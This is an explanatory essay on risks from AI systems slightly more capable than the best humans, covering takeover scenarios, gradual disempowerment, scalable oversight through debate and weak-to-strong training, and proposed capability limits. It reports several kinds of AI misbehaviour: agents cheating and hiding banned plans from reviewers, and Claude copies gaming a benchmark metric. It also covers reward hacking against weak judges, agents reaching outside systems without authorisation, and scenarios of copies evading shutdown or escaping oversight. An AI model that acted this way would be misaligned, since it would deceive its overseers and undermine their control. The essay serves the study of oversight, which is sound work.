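A more speculative worry is that an AI system could favour research that suits its own aims. Suppose it ranks twenty proposals and a laboratory funds the top five. The system could stop a project that might expose the system's faults by moving it from fifth place to sixth, without making a false statement. Bowkis and colleagues list steering a body of research among the tasks that people find hard to supervise.

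Neither experiment found steering of this kind. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method to get a better score by chance. Some agents tried to disguise banned plans from the reviewer. The cheating was aimed at better scores rather than influence over the field, but Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined system might hide its cheating better. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating.

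The main reply to both worries is that people still decide what to study and can check the results. In these experiments, people picked the faults, the tests and the research questions, and the NeurIPS authors easily recognised bad papers. Anthropic also says that human inspection remains essential. But as AI does a growing share of laboratories' research, people may still formally decide what to study, but choose from a list that an AI system wrote. A funder could test such a list by also funding a few randomly chosen proposals near the bottom and seeing how they turn out.

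## Could a small lead be enough for a catastrophe?

People could probably reverse most of the harms described so far. A laboratory can change its research priorities, and opinions changed by a conversation often drift back. A catastrophe, as defined here, is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three kinds: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of regaining it.

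Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence of a severe disaster is not enough to establish any of the three. Someone who predicts extinction, for example, has to explain why people scattered across the world would all fail to stop the process, survive it or adapt to it. Nobody can test this by experiment, so most of what follows is argument rather than measurement.

### Many copies of a human-level system

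Many arguments that AI could overpower humanity assume a superintelligence, but Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, does not. He imagines AI systems that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, about as well as a person, and supposes that they cooperate to overthrow humanity. He asks only whether they could succeed, leaving aside why they would want to.

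His answer depends on the difference between two costs. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a developer who has just finished training already has enough computers to run a very large number of copies. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need. He assumes that training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second:

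$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{operations}}{10^{14}\ \text{operations per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 317\ \text{million years}$$

The computing used for training would therefore be enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each. If the training took a year, the same computers could run all of those copies at once. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. They could also earn money to rent more computers and look for cheaper ways to run themselves, so Karnofsky thinks their number could reach billions.

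The result changes a lot with the inputs. Karnofsky assumes a running cost one tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the report's running cost and keeping his training cost would give about 32 million copies. But he notes that using all of the report's central assumptions, including those about training, would raise the total.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a version with fewer, faster copies. He writes that, at the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, the computers used to train a model could run millions of instances of it. He expects each to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or physical processes could hold them back. At those speeds, a million copies would do as much thinking as 10 million to 100 million people.

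### How many agents are running now?

In August 2026, over 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says the figure covers the company's most-used internal platform. Karnofsky's 300 million is about 10,000 times as many. Even if each agent worked at ten times human speed, the 30,000 would do the work of 300,000 people, a thousandth of Karnofsky's figure.

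This comparison leaves out the copies of Claude that customers use and all the AI systems that other companies run. But an agent is not yet equivalent to a skilled employee. Mint reports that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area of research and development that Anthropic measured. A monitor also checked every action before the agent could carry it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. The agents made over a billion decisions in the month, so the monitor blocked more than 20,000, though a blocked action would not necessarily have done harm.

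Copies of one model also tend to think alike, as Anthropic's nine copies of Claude did when they weren't given separate starting suggestions, so a hundred million copies might come up with far fewer ideas than a hundred million people. But their similarity could make it easier for them to cooperate, which Karnofsky's argument depends on heavily.

If the copies started causing trouble, people could try to switch off their servers. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AI systems would probably get around this, for instance by persuading people to rent servers on its behalf. He doesn't think running fewer copies would remove the danger either. One system that escaped could make money and rent computers to run more copies, and if people had held back from running many copies themselves, plenty of unused computing power would be available.

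He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who have mostly avoided hopeless fights can start fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning. In 2026, groups of AI agents reached outside systems without authorisation. Ghaffary reports that these included systems belonging to the startup Hugging Face. The incidents show that agents can get past limits their developers intended, but not that these agents were seeking power or could have kept it once people responded.

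### Ideas just beyond human reach

A single system might also do great damage by finding an idea that people had narrowly missed. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, includes this possibility in the argument she criticises in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She uses "superhuman" for systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her essay is one of the few to address this range of ability directly.

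She gives an example from mathematics. Suppose several people can solve problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Humanity as a whole can't solve one either, because adding more people stuck at 9 doesn't help. The first AI system to solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet it would do something no group of people could. The two AtCoder problems that only OpenAI's system solved are a similar case, though people with more time might have solved them.

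Grace thinks a small lead matters most where progress depends on a few exceptional people, or where few people are working on a problem. A neglected field could therefore be more dangerous than a crowded one, because people are less likely to have already found the hardest ideas they are capable of finding.

Unlike a proof, which is finished once someone has found it, a destructive idea usually needs materials, equipment and testing before it can hurt anyone. Each of these requirements gives other people a chance to notice or to refuse to help. Nobody knows how many dangerous ideas are slightly beyond human reach, and people's failure to find them isn't reassuring, because that would be true however many there were.

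### Why cleverness may not bring power

Grace argues that people owe most of their power to what they share with each other. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can buy drinks from across the ocean. He can do this because he lives in a society that has shipping and refrigeration, neither of which he invented.

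On this view, a system twice as clever as anyone else could buy a larger share of the technology everyone already uses, but its technology would not be twice as good. To build something new, it would have to compete with whole organisations. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann.

Intelligence is also a modest advantage in ordinary life. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Such comparisons are more relevant to weakly superhuman systems, which are by definition close to the best people, than to superintelligence, which may differ from people far more than people differ from each other.

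An AI system would also start with disadvantages. It can't vote or own property, its earnings normally go to its owner, and people have good reason not to trust it. Grace adds that corporations are already far more capable than any individual, pursue goals that don't fully match human interests, and seek power. They cause serious problems, but people mostly keep them under control. Anyone who expects AI to be harder to control needs to explain which difference between AI and corporations would make it so.

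She also doubts that a takeover would be worthwhile for most goals. Suppose a system can get 70% of what it wants by doing its job. A takeover attempt would get it everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 70%. A system with a small lead would rarely have a chance that high, but it might misjudge its chances, as KataGo typically did when losing to its specially trained opponent.

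These points weigh heavily against one slightly superhuman system taking over the world alone, but they are much weaker against Karnofsky's millions of copies, which could form a society of their own. Grace accepts this, and even expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She thinks the result depends on how much thinking AI systems do in total and how much of it serves their own goals.

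If that amount stayed small for decades, people would have time to learn to deal with attempts to gain power. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint. That is one company's measurement of its own work, but it makes a slow introduction look less likely than it did in 2022. A system with a small lead might also use that lead to help build a much stronger successor.

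### Short tasks and long plans

Seizing power would presumably take a long plan, and AI may have less of an advantage at long plans. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, distinguish work that people can judge soon after it is done from work they can't. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can be confident that a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has tried it.

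Barak and Edelman, two computer scientists, expect AI to be most useful for the first kind of work, mainly because the world is hard to predict. Complex weather models beat simple ones for forecasts of days or weeks, but beyond that even the best model does little better than a historical average. Plans that depend on how millions of people will react over several years may have the same problem, in which case intelligence beyond a certain level would do little to improve predictions.

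They also think long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose a system gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. It would finish a 100-step task 37% of the time but a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time, so it would have very few successes of the longer task to learn from.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. On a Swedish army entrance test, men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors scored 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that information-processing skill matters less for long-range decisions. But high pay doesn't prove that executives make good decisions, and companies may choose them for their connections or confidence.

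Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a prominent language model, and AI systems now work for much longer, sometimes for days. Claude Opus 4.8's uneven record as a researcher still partly fits their distinction, since the model did well only when it could check its score while working.

A commenter on the essay objected that, to cause a catastrophe, an AI system would need a large advantage in only one kind of long-range plan. Showing that AI has no edge in most such plans doesn't rule out a large advantage in one. But Barak and Edelman assumed systems far better than people in many fields. If they are right that even those systems would gain little from long-range planning, a weakly superhuman one should gain less.

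### Defenders would have AI too

Barak and Edelman also argue that in a conflict with AI, people would have AI systems of their own, including ones that write more secure software and monitor other AI. They doubt that a company run entirely by AI would have an overwhelming advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

Grace points out that an AI system that makes art would be much faster than an artist from 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist from late 2022 with an image generator. So a system that narrowly beats unaided people may have no lead over people using slightly older AI.

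Cold Takes replies that a balance of power among companies and governments is little help if their AI systems side with each other against people. Whether that would happen is one of the main points of disagreement. If everyone used copies of the same model, a fault that made one copy turn against its users might affect every copy. Using systems from different developers should reduce that risk, though similar training methods could produce similar faults.

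A developer usually has a new model before anyone else, so for a while its staff may be the only people defending against it, with just older systems to help them. That period would be less dangerous if the new model were only slightly better than the previous one.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that involves no AI rebellion and no sudden jump in ability. It begins by arguing that the economy, culture and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people, which limits how badly the institutions can treat them.

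Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money by working. About 60% of US economic output goes to workers. If AI did the work more cheaply, much of that income would go to whoever owned the AI, adding to the concentration of money discussed earlier. Companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't. People might also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make the change harder to reverse.

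Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. AI systems could keep producing and spreading such an ideology after it had stopped doing people any good.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that loses too much support may fall. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future in which AI replaces much of this human work to countries that live mainly on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for its policing would need its citizens even less.

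Problems in one area could also make the others worse. Rich AI companies could lobby for laws that favoured them, and use advertising to make those laws popular. Some remedies would create new risks. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people who had lost their jobs wouldn't be poor, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

At first people might be richer than ever while their share of economic influence shrank. Later, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy, until some people couldn't afford basic necessities. Every AI system involved could be following its owner's instructions, so Kulveit and colleagues argue that making individual systems obedient would not prevent this.

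One objection is that people would still own the AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the advantages but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This example is less worrying than it sounds, because the power passed to other people. Grace's point about trust also applies, since people may prefer to keep a human in an important job even if a machine is slightly better.

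People may be less cautious in practice. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* describes how the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and briefly went offline, after which millions of people went back to using it to check facts. Checking a fact is much less serious than handing a court or an army over to AI, so this shows only that people adopt unreliable AI quickly when little seems to be at stake.

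A more basic objection, from Sienicki and Sienicki, is that handing decisions to AI does not permanently disempower people as long as they can still take those decisions back. The early steps of the argument are plausible because similar things have happened before, but the permanent loss of control has no precedent. Kulveit and colleagues themselves stress that every government so far has needed people.

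### How large would the lead have to be?

Whether a small lead would be enough for a system to seize power depends on how many times it would have to succeed. Suppose it faces ten separate contests with defenders, none of which can end in a draw, and its lead in each is the Elo lead shown. A negative lead means the system is weaker than the defenders.

| Elo lead | Wins one contest | Wins all ten | Wins at least one of ten |
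|---|---|---|---|
| −400 | 9% | under 0.1% | 61% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 64% | 1.2% | over 99.9% |
| 400 | 91% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 800 | 99% | 91% | over 99.9% |

If a takeover requires ten successes in a row, a system with a 100-point lead would almost always fail, and one with a 400-point lead would still fail more often than not. But if one success could do permanent damage, even a system much weaker than the defenders could be dangerous. So at this level of ability, an unusually destructive idea is more worrying than a complicated plot. Real contests would also affect each other, since an early win could bring the system resources and an early defeat could alert everyone.

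Karnofsky's scenario does not require individual AIs to have any lead in ability. The AI copies would have to be numerous, cooperative, and able to work for long periods without human help. A slightly better model would make each copy somewhat more useful, but doubling the number of copies might matter more.

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to be better than the best people either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people already use AI widely for songs, stories and analysis because it is cheap and can suit each user, even though it can't always match the best human work. But most people would lose their income only if AI became good enough and cheap enough at nearly everything, because a system that beat everyone at ten tasks would still leave people with jobs doing the others. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse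 before AI can do every task, so rising pay would be a poor sign that people were keeping their economic influence.

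## Can people check work that is slightly better than their own?

People can guard against bad advice, poor research or harmful plans from an AI system by checking its work before acting on it. People often check work they couldn't have done themselves. For example, a diner can tell that a meal is burnt without knowing how to cook. But if a system is better at a task than its checker, the checker won't be able to see some of its mistakes. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let weaker judges, human or AI, supervise more capable systems.

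### When checking is easier than doing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. Similarly, a mathematician may need years to find a proof, but once it is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check it without any mathematical insight. The program therefore works as well on a proof from an AI system far better than any mathematician as on one from a student.

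Strategic advice is much harder to check. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to open a branch in Brazil, and the system recommends waiting three years and gives ten reasons. The directors can check the facts behind each reason, but they may not think of a consideration that outweighs all ten. If the company waits and does well, they still won't know whether opening at once would have been better.

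Like the manager in the earlier example, a checker who disagrees with a better system will often be the one who is wrong. Suppose a system gets 50 out of 1,000 answers wrong, and the checker objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. She objects to 40 wrong answers and 95 right ones, so the system is right in about 70% of the cases where she objects. If she then defers to the system, she will let through the 40 mistakes she had caught. Her objections still help show which answers need a closer look.

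### Cotra's proposal to practise early

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed that researchers practise on models that already contained more knowledge than their users had. She called a model "narrowly superhuman" if it had the potential to outperform some large group of people at a particular task. This is a much easier standard to meet than weakly superhuman, because the group could be the users of an online forum.

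Cotra's main example was GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Its training text contained a lot about illness, but when someone asked for medical advice, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted to find out how people with less medical knowledge than the model could get it to give its best advice.

One of her suggested methods, "sandwiching", places a model between two groups of people. Non-experts train the model with whatever help researchers can devise, and experts, who take no part in the training, judge the result at the end. For example, people who can't program could train a model to write code, and professional programmers could then grade the code. Go is poorly suited to this method because the result of each game already provides a reliable training signal.

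Sandwiching stops working once no expert is better than the model. Cotra started by assuming that methods that had worked across many subjects and levels of human skill would have a good chance of still working when a model went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. If she is right, people can learn to supervise a slightly superhuman system before they have one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw value in this kind of work but objected to Cotra's framing. Yudkowsky thought the more important problem was that nobody knew where GPT-3's medical knowledge was or how to make the model use it. He argued that training the model from outside until its answers improved would not help people understand how it worked. Hubinger worried that researchers would spend their time on product engineering, and preferred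 to work directly on getting models to answer honestly. Cotra replied that a focus on honesty might lead people to correct only mistakes they could already see, and Hubinger said this made him more convinced of her idea.

Yudkowsky also warned against assuming that a method would keep working on systems more capable than the best people. An experiment might succeed only because the model was too weak to understand its judges' psychology, or because training had not pushed it very hard to please them. He wanted researchers to list such conditions, since any of them could fail in a more capable system.

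### How debate works

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed another method, debate, in 2018. It gives the judge a second AI system to point out what the first one got wrong:

1. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers to a question.
2. Each criticises the other's arguments, usually over several rounds.
3. A weaker judge, human or AI, decides which side is right.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner gets a reward.

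Suppose the question is whether a company's 1,024 expenses add up to £80,000. One debater says they do and gives a subtotal for each half of the list. The other picks the subtotal it says is wrong, and the first debater splits that half in the same way. After ten rounds they are arguing about one expense, and the judge only has to look at one receipt.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the mathematical result behind the proposal. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory, even if solving them takes an extremely long time. Real debaters don't play perfectly, and a long argument can contain a flaw that neither of them can find. Strategic advice also doesn't divide neatly into small items that a judge can check.

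### Does debate help human judges?

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can often ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people are already in the judge's position when they decide whether to accept one model's answer. In the experiments it reviews, judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

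*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes five experiments with 507 people. The researchers chose scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, which would be built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Roughly half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

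Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The gain from debate is encouraging, but the final accuracy was only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so some of its gain may be due to an unluckily low starting score. The best result came from weighted votes by groups of judges, whose accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

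Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy was 58.4%, up from 50.6%, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### AI judges

People can't read every answer an AI system produces, so developers often use a weaker AI model as the judge. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, but that drop was not statistically significant. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

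In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve programming or visual puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker judge decide whether the solution was correct. In three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, the critic improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. With a simpler prompt, one of those gains was only 7 points. In the other two pairings, the critic had no measurable effect.

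In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the stronger model was better at solving the puzzles but no better at recognising a correct solution. Similarly, a weakly superhuman system may be slightly better than people at doing a task but no better at judging the results, and would then be little use as a critic. But five pairings are a small sample, and every puzzle had an answer that a program could check.

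Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in these experiments, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first response. A less combative format may also help some judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse. That comparison used only one pair of arguing models.

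### Can debate stop a model from fooling its judge?

A model rewarded for pleasing a judge tends to learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, much as the models in El and Zou's experiment learned to please an audience. Researchers call this "reward hacking". The Google DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) mentions "slightly-superhuman AI" as a future case of the problem, since people may be unable to evaluate its work accurately.

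Researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged its solutions without having the correct answers. When the judge read only the solutions, its approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. In a second version, the same model also learned to act as a critic in a debate, and the critic received whatever share of the judge's votes the solution lost. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

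Debate also raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The judge scored 66.7% when it tried the problems itself, so the trained model finished only eight points ahead of it. This is therefore a fairly close test of supervising a slightly better system, though the judge was a model rather than a person and the subject had clear answers.

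The method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's responses. In early experiments without limits, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining complicated points. Human judges may also be swayed by length. In the experiments with expert persuaders, AI's advantage seemed to come mostly from how much it could write in the time available.

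### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and tries to get good results anyway. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models to stand in for people and large models to stand in for superhuman AI. Their experiment at OpenAI had four steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor.
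2. Have the weak supervisor label new examples, mistakes included.
3. Train a large model on those labels.
4. Separately train the large model on correct answers, to find its "strong ceiling", meaning how well it can do with perfect supervision.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result under weak supervision} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

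If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the large model scores 75% after learning from the supervisor, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5.

A large student model can outperform its weaker teacher because it has already learned a lot about the task from earlier training. The teacher's labels only need to indicate which of the student's abilities to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof that relies on simplifying assumptions.

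In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on language tasks using answers from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers, even where they differed from the weaker model's. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task much closer to how developers train chatbots. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work badly for superhuman models without further improvements.

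The results on language tasks are somewhat reassuring, because the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 was much larger than a small lead over the best people. But GPT-4 had learned from text by people who could already do those tasks. Knowledge that no human has would not appear in that text in the same way, so it might be harder to elicit. A future model may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make it easier for the model to give the answer a human supervisor expects than the right one.

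PGR is also less informative about small leads. If the supervisor scores 88%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 89%, the PGR is again 0.5, but the student beats the supervisor by only one percentage point, so ordinary variation between training runs could change the PGR substantially.

Anthropic's nine copies of Claude reached a PGR of 0.97 on weak-to-strong training, with very small models as both teacher and student. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. Anthropic later tried a different method from the same experiment, one that had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4, where it added only half a point.

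Some copies of Claude found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries. It also warned that AI systems doing research could come to invent methods too strange for people to verify, even though people would be relying on those methods to check AI.

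### What happens as the gap grows?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how supervision depends on the gap in ability between the supervisor and the supervised. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. Each model got one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini, based on how often it won in each role. The researchers compared these ratings with the model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot replies.

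They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and finally level off once it had mastered the game. Using lines fitted to the results, they estimated how often supervision would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
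| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so Debate is less safe than it looks beside the others. In Wargames, more capable models were hardly any better at escaping, so the low figure probably has little to do with the gap, and the game seems to have favoured the Houdini from the start. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to spot.

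Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect which replies people like, so they measure ability imperfectly. The models were also following instructions to misbehave, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

### A chain of overseers

A 400-point gap is at the upper end of what could count as a small lead. Engels and colleagues also studied how to cross such a gap in smaller steps. A trusted overseer supervises a slightly stronger system. If the supervision works, that system becomes the trusted overseer of the next one, and so on. The estimates in the table already assume the number of steps that gives the best chance of success.

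Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The table below gives a simplified example in which each added point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. The overseer's "head start" is its Elo advantage over a system with the same general ability. This advantage is large when checking is easier than cheating.

| Overseer's head start | One step of 400 points | Two steps of 200 | Four steps of 100 |
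|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Dividing the gap into steps makes oversight less likely to succeed if the overseer has no head start, because the overseer is the weaker side at every step. A few steps help an overseer that has a head start, but each extra step is another chance to fail. In the same example, an overseer facing a single lead of 100 points would succeed 36% of the time with no head start, 85% with a head start of 400, and 98% with a head start of 800. The size of a small lead can therefore matter less than how much easier it is to check than to cheat.

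Even a 98% chance of success may not be enough if the contest is repeated. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. If a single failure meant losing control permanently, an overseer with a 98% chance each time would reach that point after about 34 contests. Real contests may also not be independent, because an overseer with a hidden fault could pass it on to every later system in the chain.

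### Google DeepMind's approach

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm. The plan covers systems that reach the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is Level 4 on the company's scale. It is one of the few detailed safety plans for systems around the level of the best people.

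They expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens, especially when systems work quickly and in large numbers. Their first line of defence therefore begins with "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. For example, a person reviewing a long program might miss a fault but recognise it once an AI critic points to the right line. Developers then use these judgements to train the system, and look for situations where it needs more supervision to behave well. The plan also includes monitoring what the system does and restricting what it can access, in case the training fails.

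The plan relies on what Shah and colleagues call "approximate continuity", the assumption that general ability won't make large jumps as long as developers increase computing power and research effort fairly gradually. Developers could then test safeguards on each new system, fix the problems they find, and prepare for the next few increases in scale without having to prepare for unlimited ability. The assumption doesn't limit how fast progress happens in calendar time, and Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could speed it up so much that people would have very little time to react.

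If capabilities jumped between versions, a successful test of a safeguard on one system would be little evidence that it would work on the next. For example, if a safeguard worked when the system was 50 Elo points ahead of its overseers, and the next version were 500 points ahead, developers would be relying on a test done under very different conditions. Cotra's hope that methods will keep working just past the level of the best people has the same weakness.

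Even if general ability rises smoothly, particular skills may not. In one year, OpenAI's programming systems went from second place in one contest division to a wide lead over all the human finalists. Gradual improvement could also bring a system to the point where it can tell when people are testing it or predict which mistakes they will miss. The safeguard's test results might then look better just as it stopped working.

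The debate experiments give some idea of whether supervision itself changes gradually. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. That fits the hope that developers can notice a problem and adjust. Less reassuringly, Elasky and colleagues found that critics helped a great deal in some pairings and not at all in others, and that the difference in puzzle-solving ability between the two models did not predict which. A developer could therefore replace a model with a slightly different one and lose most of the benefit of debate.

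Developers could look for such failures by having non-experts supervise each new system and recording how the supervisors' accuracy changes. Once no expert is clearly better than the system, developers would need to measure this accuracy on tasks whose answers become known later, such as forecasts, or can be checked by a program, such as formal proofs. Those are also the tasks people need the least help supervising.

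## What limits on ability, use and influence have been proposed?

People who can't reliably check an AI system's work could instead limit how capable it becomes, which tasks it does, or how it tries to influence people. Several proposals would allow AI a small lead over the best humans and try to prevent a larger one.

### Goertzel's "AI Nanny"

A capability ceiling is a limit on how capable a system may become. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building one "mildly superhuman" AI system to keep all the others below such a ceiling. He expected technology to bring on a "Singularity", a transformation so fast that nobody could predict the result, and he wanted the system to delay it while people worked out how to make it go well.

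Goertzel's AI Nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include blocking technologies that threatened its work, avoiding actions a strong majority of people would oppose, and not rapidly increasing its own intelligence. It would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel's later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent a Singularity forever.

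Goertzel thought that nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that small groups would be able to do more and more damage with less money and skill. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a system that could safely become far more intelligent than people.

Goertzel's word "mildly" is misleading, because he suggests that the Nanny might be as far above humans as humans are above apes. The plan seems to need a gap of that size. When critics asked how the Nanny would notice someone building a smarter rival, Goertzel compared the task to a very intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. A weakly superhuman Nanny would have much more trouble. With a 100-point Elo lead over the people hiding each of ten secret projects, it would catch all ten only about 1% of the time, though its cameras and robots would improve those odds.

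Goertzel accepts that nobody can specify the Nanny's goals perfectly. He would tell it to consider that it might have misunderstood them, but admits that it could misunderstand that instruction too. Someone would also have to put it in charge, either through unusually close cooperation between governments or without asking everyone's permission.

### Aguirre's limits on computing power

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, proposes limiting computing power. His 2025 essay, Keep the Future Human, gives example limits of 10^27 operations for training a system and 10^20 operations per second for running it. The US government would first ask companies to stop training runs above the limit, and then require them to register any run above 10^25 operations. Large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. Later,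 an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites would oversee the limits, and could lower them as better algorithms achieved more with each operation.

Aguirre also wants to keep three properties from coming together at full strength: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has the first, GPT-4 the second and AlphaFold the third. "Intelligence" here means matching human experts at the tasks a system does best. An appendix sets out rules for different combinations:

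| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
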